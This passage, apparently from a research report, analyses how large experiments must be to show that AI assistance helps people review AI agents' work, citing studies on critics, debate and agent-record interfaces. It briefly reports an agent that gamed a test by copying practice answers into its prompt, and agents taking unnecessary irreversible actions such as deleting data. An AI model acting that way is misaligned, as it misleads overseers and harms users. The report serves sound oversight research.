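Measuring detection directly takes a smaller sample than measuring overall accuracy, and the advantage grows as flaws become rarer. Halving the share of flawed work doubles the sample size needed for detection but more than triples the one needed for overall accuracy.

A study with 50 episodes per condition would still be far too small, because each condition would contain only 10 flawed episodes. Fisher's exact test would detect a rise in the share of flaws caught from 50% to 80% in 13% of such studies, and a rise to 100% in only 62%. Planting flaws in sound episodes would increase the number of flawed ones.

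An assistant can raise detection simply by making reviewers more suspicious, and a study that measures only detection would miss the sound work they wrongly reject. With 20% of episodes flawed, a 30-point rise in detection would add nothing to overall accuracy if reviewers also rejected 7.5 points more of the sound work. Researchers need to report accuracy on flawed and sound work separately. The estimate for sound work will be more precise because there is more of it.

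### AI critiques for human reviewers

Agent episodes often consist largely of code, so experiments on code review resemble them more closely than experiments on exam questions do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out problems in code. Contractors reviewed short programs, either alone or starting from a critique by CriticGPT, and took about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing how they had been produced.

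Raters preferred the reviews written with CriticGPT 60.4% of the time. The paper gives a 69% interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, which is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval would be. An interval this wide corresponds to roughly 430 independent comparisons, for which the MDE is about 7 points above an even split, so the 10-point advantage is well supported.

All the programs in this comparison had known bugs, so correct code could not dilute the effect. But the experiment measured whether the reviews were better, not whether they led to better decisions. To measure decisions as well, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, where one passed its tests and the other failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them choose. Dilution can't explain this result, because every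 pair contained a faulty program. The researchers suspect that the critic could not spot bugs in solutions to such difficult problems.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers and over 50 hours of recorded reviewing. Developers who started from an AI-written review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. They concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and searched less elsewhere. With 29 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious problems, but the change in where developers looked is a plausible reason to expect no improvement.

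A larger and more recent study from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also found that the form of the help matters. Participants rated whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences about which its AI fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right on only 60% of these, while unaided people were right on 69%. Nine further groups, of about 72 people each, received different forms of help.

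The best form of assistance showed search results and selected quotations but hid the AI's reasoning and verdict. It raised accuracy by 4 points, to 73% (p = 0.023). Each condition had roughly 1,200 ratings of these sentences, so the MDE is about 5 points, larger than the observed gain, even before adjusting for clustering. A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons with the unaided group would raise the p-value to about 0.2.

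The other forms of help had no significant effect on average, but some of them had opposite effects that offset each other. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. With the quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall significantly where it was wrong. A study that reported only overall accuracy could not have distinguished help that people ignored from help that misled them as often as it informed them.

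Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with about 470 people per condition, from a pool that had become more practiced. The quotations no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.65), and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. That improvement is larger than the benefit of the best assistant, so if a study had tested one condition after the other, the effect of practice could easily have been attributed to the assistant.

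## Reviewing the records of computer-using agents: 12 people and 48 judgments per condition

A computer-using agent operates a web browser and other software for a person and leaves a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of that record helps people notice when the agent's answer is wrong.

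The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research whose ordinary record contains its plan, actions and screenshots. The new interface kept all of this and added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the assumptions the agent had made, and links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers wrote these additions by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark for that requirement.

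Twelve employees of a large technology firm each reviewed eight completed runs, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per run. They then said whether the answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
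| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per review | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |

The paper reports only overall accuracy, but the counts in the second and third rows follow from its average confidence ratings. Reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The entire 4-point gain comes from two right answers that reviewers rejected when they used the ordinary record.

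### What the study could detect

With a 72.9% baseline and 48 independent judgments per condition, the minimum detectable effect is about 21 points. The observed gain is half a standard error from zero (p = 0.64), and its 95% interval runs from −13 to +21 points. Detecting a true gain of 4 points would require about 1,700 judgments per condition, or more than 420 participants doing eight reviews each.

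The study was even less sensitive to improvements in catching wrong answers, because each condition had only 24 chances to catch one. The interface would have had to raise the share caught from 54% to about 90% for the study to have 80% power.

These figures ignore clustering, which is severe here. All 12 people reviewed the same eight runs, so their judgments of wrong answers cover only four such answers. Wrong answers can differ greatly in how hard they are to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered programs with hidden defects. Participants found and fixed the defect 8% of the time on one task and 75% on another.

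Using every run in both conditions largely removes this problem, but the number of runs still limits how small the MDE can get, as the number of items did in Khan and colleagues' debate study. If the interface's benefit varied across runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the MDE could not fall below about 20 points. Recruiting 420 people to review the same eight runs would therefore not be enough to show that the interface helps with agent runs in general.

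### Whether "no meaningful effect" follows

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. They acknowledge that the study "does not have high power due to resource constraints", so they report effect sizes with confidence intervals. However, the interval for accuracy doesn't support their conclusion.

The paper reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. It treats 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g is 0.18 with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. That interval is roughly −12 to +22 percentage points, close to the one calculated from the counts.

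This effect size depends on how many runs each person reviewed, although the paper says effect sizes "do not rely on sample size". The published value matches a calculation using the spread of participants' average scores. An average of four judgments is noisy, which makes the standard deviation large and g small, a problem that reporting the gain in percentage points avoids. If each person had reviewed 16 runs per condition and everyone were equally skilled, the same 4-point gain would give a g of about 0.36.

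The study does show that the interface probably did not raise accuracy on these runs by much more than 20 points. An equivalence test would need about 1,300 independent judgments per condition to have 80% power to rule out gains or losses of more than 5 points, even if the interface had no effect.

A worthwhile gain is also plausible. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an agent's answer on the web page. Each of 92 people completed eight tasks, half with the highlights and half without, and half of the answers were incorrect. Accuracy rose from 65% without the highlights to 77% with them. With 368 judgments per condition, the MDE is between 9 and 10 points, and the gain would remain significant with a design effect of up to 3.3. If the Microsoft interface had also raised accuracy by 12 points, a study with 48 judgments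 per condition would have found a significant gain only about 30% of the time.

### The faster error-finding

The main benefit reported in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' paper is that people found errors faster with the new interface. When reviewers caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. The effect size is −0.65, but the interval in the paper's table runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. An ordinary t-test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.10. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of about 70 seconds, but the observed saving was 41 seconds.

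Across all reviews, the saving was only 12 seconds, or 5%, with an effect size of −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26). Reviewers may have found errors faster, but the evidence does not establish that they did.

The larger saving also comes from a comparison that random assignment doesn't protect. The comparison includes only reviews in which someone caught an error, and these may involve different people or runs in each condition. If the new interface led people to catch more easy errors and fewer hard ones, the average time would fall even if nobody worked faster.

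An earlier study in the same paper also gives reason for caution about the design. Twelve people tried three ways of summarizing a run: a flowchart, a text with citations, and a specification that listed requirements and assumptions. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification, and the researchers built the new interface mainly on the specification. With 23 judgments of wrong answers per design, the MDE from a 39% baseline is about 40 points, which is larger than the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification may have come out ahead because of luck or easier tasks. It was also the slowest, at 525 seconds per review compared with about 390 for each of the others.

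### Why time is often easier to detect than accuracy

A yes-or-no judgment is noisy and has limited room to improve. At 73% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single judgment is 44 percentage points, and the largest possible gain is 27 points, or 0.6 standard deviations. Review times in the Microsoft study averaged 233 seconds with a standard deviation of 76 seconds, so an interface that halved the average time would produce a difference of 1.5 standard deviations.

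If the reviews are treated as independent, 48 per condition are enough to detect a time saving of about 43 seconds, or 19%. A gain in accuracy would have to eliminate more than three-quarters of the reviewers' mistakes to be equally detectable. Comparing each person's times with and without the interface can lower the MDE further by removing differences in reading speed. A graded score for review quality has some of the same advantages.

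*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how well people checked default judgments with and without an AI assistant. Default judgments are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. The paper directly compares the three outcomes, reporting averages for 204 paired case reviews. The last column shows roughly how many pairs would give 80% power if the true effect equaled the observed one.

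| Outcome | Change with the assistant | p-value | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per requirement | −12.8 s (−26%) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 40 |
| Accuracy | +5.3 points | 0.0001 | 105 |
| Confidence (out of 100) | +2.2 | 0.17 | 850 |

Time was the easiest effect to detect and confidence was the hardest, though both are continuous measures. How easily an effect can be detected depends on how much the assistance changes the outcome relative to its noise. Nguyen and colleagues' extension raised accuracy by 12 points but saved only 6 of 73 seconds.

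### Why time and confidence cannot stand in for accuracy

A reviewer can save time by finding the evidence sooner or by checking less of it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defect, but the comparison still shows that speed can be a misleading measure of efficiency, since an assistant that persuaded people to stop looking would also make them faster.

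Confidence was no better a guide to whether participants had resolved a defect. They failed to resolve 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect (p = 0.014).

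In the Microsoft study, confidence rose most where reviewers were wrong:

| Reviewer's decision | Confidence, ordinary record | Confidence, new interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People using the ordinary record were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. That would be a serious drawback, because a team might use reviewers' confidence to decide which runs need a second look. The green check marks could plausibly explain the change, since some of them marked requirements as met when the agent had not met them.

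However, the evidence for the effect is weak. The first row compares 11 judgments with another 11, and an ordinary t-test gives p = 0.053. Its interval is the only one of the nine in the paper's table that excludes zero, and with nine comparisons, one false positive would not be surprising. The result is a good reason to measure confidence separately for right and wrong decisions in a larger study.

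### Reading a record and judging the work

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found a clearer time saving with even fewer people. Eight participants answered questions about agents' records, such as which files an agent had produced or how it had spent its time. They used the new AgentGUI interface for one run and an existing dashboard for another, with 14 or 15 questions per run. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, a reduction of 38% (p = 0.023). Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% (p = 0.031), although an unusually low score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to the gain.

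The researchers averaged each person's answers and used an exact permutation test. If the interface made no difference, each participant's two labels could just as plausibly be swapped, which gives 256 possible combinations for eight participants. In six of these combinations, the average difference is at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023. With five participants, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or 0.063, so no time saving, however large, could have been significant.

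The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 19 seconds. A saving would have to be around 45 seconds to reach significance, and the MDE is about 60 seconds, slightly more than the observed 55. The 38% figure may therefore be too high, for the same reason that significant gains in small debate studies tend to be too large. The same calculation gives an MDE of about 16 points for accuracy.

The more important limitation is that participants looked up information but did not decide whether to accept the agent's work. In one of the four runs, the agent broke its instructions by writing answers to the practice questions into its final prompt. It then scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test. Someone could correctly report how long that agent worked and which files it wrote without noticing that the result was worthless.

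In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent while it was still working, with 48 participants on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success in correcting such actions did not improve as much.

Part of that contrast could come from sample size. Suppose each of the 48 participants provided one yes-or-no outcome under each strategy, with a 50% baseline. The MDE between two strategies would be about 27 points, or 33 after a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons. If each strategy had its own 12 participants, the MDE would be about 48 points even without the correction.

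Only sessions in which a problematic action occurs can show whether people intervene successfully. If one occurred in half of the 48 sessions per strategy, only 24 would be usable, and the MDE would rise from 27 to about 37 points. A strategy that prevents problems also leaves fewer of them to study, and those that remain may be harder to correct. Measuring the proportion of all sessions that end without an uncorrected problem would use every session and capture the benefits of both prevention and correction.

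### Minutes of review instead of hours

The reviewing in the Microsoft study took about six hours in total. The runs that Zhao and colleagues used were longer than most question-answering tasks but lasted only 19 to 40 minutes. If reviewers needed 20 hours for each long agent episode, the same 96 judgments would take 1,920 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and the MDE would still be about 21 points.

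Longer episodes also contain errors that reviewers would be unlikely to find in five minutes. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for examining long agent runs, includes interviews with 12 researchers who had delegated work to agents. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that an incorrect if-statement had invalidated an experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

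## Which improvements tens of long episodes could not detect

*HANSEL* (2026), another experiment on reviewing agents' work, gave each of 14 people eight completed runs of a web agent. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per run to submit the correct answer. One display showed the agent's answer, its steps and links to its sources. The other reopened the web pages the agent had relied on and highlighted the evidence. Participants were right 75.0% of the time with the first display and 82.1% with the second (p = 0.29). With 56 judgments per condition, the minimum detectable effect was about 19 points, so the experiment would usually have missed a true gain of 7 points.

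### The published gains side by side

The table compares this result with the main human experiments from earlier sections. The fifth column gives the number of independent judgments per condition needed for 80% power if the true gain equaled the reported one. The last four columns give the power with 20, 30, 50 or 100 independent long agent episodes per condition.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Judgments per condition | Needed for 80% power | Power, 20 | Power, 30 | Power, 50 | Power, 100 |
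|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate against no help | 60% → 88% | 28 | about 480 | 38 | 52% | 71% | 90% | over 99% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% → 77% | 28 | 400 | 46 | 45% | 62% | 84% | 99% |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% → 75% | 18 | 400 | 110 | 22% | 31% | 48% | 77% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, highlighted evidence | 65% → 77% | 12 | 368 | 220 | 13% | 17% | 26% | 46% |
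| Michael and colleagues, human debate against consultancy | 74% → 84% | 10 | 154 and 96 | 240 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 44% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 78% → 88% | 10 | about 480 | 220 | 13% | 18% | 26% | 47% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 60% → 70% | 10 | 448 | 350 | 10% | 13% | 18% | 32% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 49% → 58% | 9 | 92 and 80 | 500 | 9% | 10% | 14% | 24% |
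| *HANSEL*, reopened pages | 75% → 82% | 7 | 56 | 520 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, linked checklist | 73% → 77% | 4 | 48 | 1,700 | 6% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | 69% → 73% | 4 | 384 | 2,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | 69% → 73% | 4 | about 1,200 | 2,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

With 30 episodes per condition, none of these comparisons reaches 80% power. With 50, only the two comparisons with 28-point gains do. Nine of the 12 gains are between 4 and 12 points, and a study with 50 episodes per condition would detect gains like these 7% to 26% of the time.

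If all 12 gains were real and as large as reported, and researchers repeated each comparison with 30 episodes per condition, they would get fewer than three significant results on average. Someone reading the other nine or so results could easily conclude that assistance rarely helps. This calculation may even overestimate how many gains small studies would detect, because significant gains in published work tend to be larger than the true ones.

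### Whether the gains would carry over to agent work

The power figures assume that a form of help would produce the same gain, from the same baseline, when people review long agent episodes as it did in these experiments. None of the experiments tested that, and there are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

Five of the rows may overstate the improvement a team could expect from a new assistant. Four of them use consultancy as the comparison, where the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A team would compare its assistant with ordinary review, which should be harder to beat. The fifth is Khan and colleagues' comparison with no help, in which unaided judges could not see the story, whereas a reviewer of an agent episode at least has the record.

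An assistant also has to find a flaw before it can point it out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI models could find the first mistake in failed agent runs. On bioinformatics tasks, where runs averaged 10 steps, the best model found it 63% of the time. The best results were 27% on software engineering and 32% on computer use, where runs averaged about 30 steps. Telling whether a run had failed at all was easier. On software engineering, the most sensitive model flagged 82% of the runs that contained a mistake, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were sound. Assistants may improve quickly, since these models were from the first half of 2026 and a small model trained for the task did better.

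Long episodes could also make help more valuable. Many participants in the Microsoft study redid the agent's task in their own browser, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have evened out performance between the two displays. In *HANSEL*, people who reached the right answer with the ordinary display had almost always left it to check other web pages, while half of the successful reviews with the new interface were done without leaving it. Nobody can repeat a three-day agent run during a review, so unaided reviewers would lose their best fallback, and an assistant that led them to the evidence might make a bigger difference.

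The closest evidence on real agent records comes from AI monitors, not people. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether organizing the records of 100 real coding sessions into linked pieces of evidence helped eight models identify decisions that the user ought to check. The models' scores changed by between −0.5 and +10 points, with a median of about +4. Human reviewers may respond differently, but a gain of 5 to 10 points seems a reasonable planning assumption for a useful assistant, and 28 points seems optimistic.

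### How often long episodes contain flaws

Researchers studying whether reviewers catch flawed work also need to know how much of the work is flawed, which depends heavily on the task and the standard. In the runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues used to test their trained model, a single attempt by a strong agent failed the automatic checks on about 18% of computer-use tasks, 24% of software tasks and 50% of bioinformatics tasks. At a 20% failure rate, 30 episodes would contain about six failures. Newer agents probably fail less often on the same tasks, which leaves fewer flawed episodes to study.

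Failed runs are also hard to spot from how they end, because the mistake often comes earlier. Annotators judged the last step correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

Some of the most serious flaws are much rarer. The researchers searched 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, such as deleting data, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that passed the automatic checks. At most 2.6% of runs contained such an action. At that rate, nearly half of samples of 30 episodes would contain none, and a study using one of those samples could not test whether reviewers notice unsafe actions.

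A strict professional standard creates the opposite problem. If every episode in an oversight study were flawed by that standard, a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything unread. The research organization Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work at that level would be rejected or sent back for revision. The newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also fell short of the standard for employees.

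Researchers can choose a mix of episodes that includes enough flawed ones to study. The public benchmark that Rahman, Kim and colleagues built has 885 failed runs and 538 correct ones. However, overall accuracy in a chosen mix may differ from overall accuracy in practice.

### What the required samples would cost

Reviewers' time is the main resource these experiments use. Reported review times range from 50 minutes for a short program to tens of hours for an AI agent's attempt to replicate a research paper. The time needed depends on whether the reviewer inspects only the finished product or the whole record. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes freelance tasks in which raters view the AI's output files in a web viewer and have the original freelancer's work for comparison. Checking only the output is quicker than reading the record, but the reviewer can miss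 an unsafe step taken on the way to a good result.

In earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues paid members of the public between about £10 and £20 an hour on average to act as judges, and Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35. People who can review days of technical work cost more. The next table uses an assumed rate of $100 an hour, with two conditions and one review per episode.

| Episodes per condition | MDE from a 75% baseline (points) | Reviews | Cost at 2 hours each | Cost at 8 hours each | Cost at 20 hours each |
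|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 60 | $12,000 | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 200 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| 250 | 10 | 500 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

At 20 hours per review, the largest study would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work, to detect a 10-point gain.

These figures exclude the time needed to establish the correct verdict for each episode. If an expert spends as long on that as a judge spends on the review, the total doubles. Some reviews will also be unusable. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, after removing people who failed an attention check or rushed, and some others at random to balance the groups. At the same rate of loss, a study would have to commission 272 reviews to keep 200, although carefully chosen experts should lose fewer.

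Producing the episodes costs much less than reviewing them. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on AI research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The main evaluation had 756 runs, and average costs ranged from about $4 to $90 per run, depending on the model. At $90 each, 500 episodes would cost $45,000, less than a twentieth of the cost of a 20-hour review of each. The whole project used about $100,000 of computing, roughly the cost of 50 such reviews.

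AI graders could lower the cost of the answer key if they were accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for a benchmark of remote work. The benchmark has become more expensive to score as models have improved. The organization tested the judge and concluded that human judges were still necessary.

### Improvements that are out of reach

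The next table shows the estimated sample size needed to detect several kinds of improvement with 80% power. Costs again assume 20-hour reviews at $100 an hour and exclude the cost of the answer key.

| Improvement | Example | Episodes per condition | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain from a low baseline | Accuracy rises from 60% to 85% | 50 | $0.2 million |
| Moderate gain | Accuracy rises from 75% to 85% | 250 | $1.0 million |
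| Small gain | Accuracy rises from 75% to 80% | 1,100 | $4.4 million |
| Gain over a high baseline | Accuracy rises from 90% to 95% | 435 | $1.7 million |
| Better detection of uncommon flaws | Reviewers catch 80% instead of 50% of flaws found in a tenth of episodes | 390 | $1.6 million |
| Better detection of rare unsafe actions | The same rise, for actions found in 2.6% of episodes | 1,500 | $6 million |
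| Difference between two good procedures | Accuracy is 85% with one and 88% with the other | 2,000 | $8 million |
| Benefit that shrinks as agents get stronger | The gain falls from 20 points to 10 | 670, for each of two agents | $5.4 million |
| Cheaper procedure that is no worse | Accuracy is 80% with both, and the study must rule out a loss of 5 points | 1,000 | $4 million |

A study with tens of episodes could detect only the improvement in the first row. Some of the others would be very useful. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, and a developer choosing between two good procedures will use the one they choose on every later episode.

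The eighth row matters most for the long-term purpose of oversight research, since people will use these procedures on stronger agents than those in the experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that tested oversight in four games, including debate and the deception game Mafia. Every procedure succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A developer would want to know early if the same were happening with its human reviewers.

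To test whether an assistant helps reviewers less as agents improve, a team would have to measure its benefit with both an older and a newer agent. Suppose reviewers are right 60% of the time without help on either agent's work. With the assistant, they are right 80% of the time on the older agent's work and 70% on the newer agent's, so the benefit falls from 20 points to 10. With 30 episodes in each of the four groups, the minimum detectable effect for the change in benefit is about 47 points. Even if the 20-point benefit disappeared entirely, the team would find a significant decline only about one time in five.

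Stronger agents also change the work being reviewed. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If a team keeps the old tasks, the newer agent leaves fewer flaws to catch. If the team chooses harder tasks, a smaller benefit may be due to the change in tasks rather than the change in agent.

### No misses in 30 flawed episodes

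Suppose a team tests one procedure on 30 flawed episodes and the reviewers catch every one. Even this perfect result does not show that they would rarely miss a flaw.

If reviewers miss a share m of flawed episodes, the probability that they catch all n in a study is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a true miss rate of 10%, they would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). That is unlikely, but not much more so than the 5% that researchers conventionally tolerate. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of exactly 5%:

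(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 30 episodes it gives a limit of 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%.

| Flawed episodes, all caught | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss makes a noticeable difference. If reviewers catch 29 of 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

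The rule counts only flawed episodes. If a fifth of all episodes are flawed, a random sample would need about 150 episodes to include 30 flawed ones. If agents take unsafe actions in 2.6% of runs, the sample would need more than 1,100 runs to include 30 unsafe ones. Researchers can avoid such large samples by planting flaws, but the limit then applies to planted flaws, which may be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. The limit also assumes that episodes are independent, so 30 versions of the same mistake provide far less reassurance than 30 different mistakes.

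The same arithmetic makes it much easier to show that a procedure is bad. If reviewers catch only 12 of 30 flawed episodes, the 95% interval for the share they catch runs from about 25% to 58%. They almost certainly miss at least two in five, so the team can conclude without a larger study that its review process needs work.

### Showing that a cheaper procedure is no worse

Because reviews are expensive, many useful improvements would aim to save time without losing accuracy. For example, a reviewer might read a summary instead of the full record, or one reviewer might replace two. Finding no significant difference in accuracy would not be enough to justify such a change.

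The appropriate analysis is a non-inferiority test. Researchers decide beforehand on the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the cheaper procedure's accuracy minus the standard procedure's. The cheaper procedure passes if the whole interval lies above a loss of that size. With a margin of 5 points, for example, an interval from −4 to +6 passes and one from −8 to +10 does not. Unlike an equivalence test, this does not require ruling out a large improvement.

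If the two procedures are equally accurate, the simple MDE formula also gives the margin the test needs to succeed 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, a 5-point margin requires about 1,000 episodes per condition, and a 10-point margin requires about 250. With only 30 episodes per condition, the margin is 29 points, so a team could conclude only that accuracy had not fallen from 80% to 51%, which is close to guessing.

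A cheaper procedure will pass more easily if it is actually more accurate. If it were 2 points more accurate, about 500 episodes per condition would be enough for the 5-point margin.

For example, *HANSEL* tested an interface meant to save time. When participants reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the new interface and 168 with the ordinary one (p < 0.001). A statistical model of all 112 reviews, including the unsuccessful ones, found a similar saving. Participants also rated their confidence higher with the new interface, at 6.1 out of 7 instead of 4.8. *HANSEL* notes that people may have trusted the displayed evidence too much, but that this did not lower overall accuracy.

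If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from −8 to +22 points, so the new interface would pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin but not with a 5-point margin. The interval is wider, from −18 to +32 points, for the runs in which the agent was wrong. In those runs, participants submitted the correct answer in 17 of 28 reviews with the ordinary display and 19 of 28 with the new one. The experiment established that the interface saves time, but it could not rule out a serious loss in people's ability to correct the agent's mistakes.

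### What tens of episodes can detect

A study with 40 to 60 episodes per condition can detect gains of 25 to 30 points if unaided reviewers do poorly. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% takes 58 episodes per condition, and detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes 39.

Both 28-point gains in the comparison table came from experiments in which AI systems supplied information from a story that judges could not see or had too little time to read. Reviewers can be in a similar position when agent records run to thousands of pages. An assistant that finds the decisive evidence in such a record might therefore produce a gain large enough to detect. The gain from an assistant that only presents the same evidence more clearly would probably be too small to detect.

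Large harms are as detectable as large improvements. A study with 58 episodes per condition has 80% power to detect a misleading assistant that lowers reviewers' accuracy from 75% to 50%. Large time savings are often even easier to detect, and *HANSEL* detected them with only 14 people.

### Why a gain too small to measure can still matter

An improvement too small for an experiment to detect can still be valuable if people use it often enough. Suppose an organization reviews 100,000 agent episodes a year, a fifth of them flawed, and its reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones. They wrongly accept the other 6,000. An assistant that raised the share caught to 75% would prevent 1,000 of those mistakes a year.

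Detecting this improvement with 80% power would take 1,250 flawed episodes per condition. If a fifth of episodes are flawed, the two conditions together would need 12,500 reviews, which is an eighth of the organization's annual total, and every episode would need an answer key. The number of episodes worldwide could also become far larger. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an Epoch AI report gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

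Small gains can also add up. Four improvements that each raised the share of flaws caught by 5 percentage points would together raise it from 70% to 90%. If an organization required a significant result for each one from studies with tens of episodes, it would probably reject all four. Testing them together would require only about 62 flawed episodes per condition, but would not show which ones helped.

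Harms can be just as hard to detect. A small study would usually miss an assistant that lowered the share of flawed episodes caught from 70% to 65%, even though the drop would let through an extra thousand a year. A small study could also favor the wrong procedure. With 30 flawed episodes per condition, reviewers using the helpful assistant would catch fewer flaws than unaided reviewers in about 28% of studies. An organization that adopted whichever procedure did better, and tossed a coin after a tie, would choose correctly about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, it would choose the procedure that lets through a thousand more flawed episodes each year.

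## How far better designs lower the threshold

The sample sizes so far assume a simple design, in which reviewers judge one set of episodes with an assistant and another set without it, and each verdict is either right or wrong. Better designs can detect smaller effects with the same number of reviews. Suppose the team can now run 40 episodes per condition. If unaided reviewers are right 60% of the time, the simple design has a minimum detectable effect of 27 percentage points.

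### Judging the same episodes in both conditions

In the simple design, one condition may get more of the hard episodes by luck. If both conditions use the same 40 episodes, difficulty affects both accuracies and largely cancels in the difference. Let v be the variance of a single result and r the correlation between the aided and unaided results for an episode. The variance of their difference is 2v(1 − r) instead of 2v, so the MDE is multiplied by √(1 − r). For the team, the MDE falls from 27 points to 26 if r is 0.1, to 23 if r is 0.3, and to 20 if r is 0.5.

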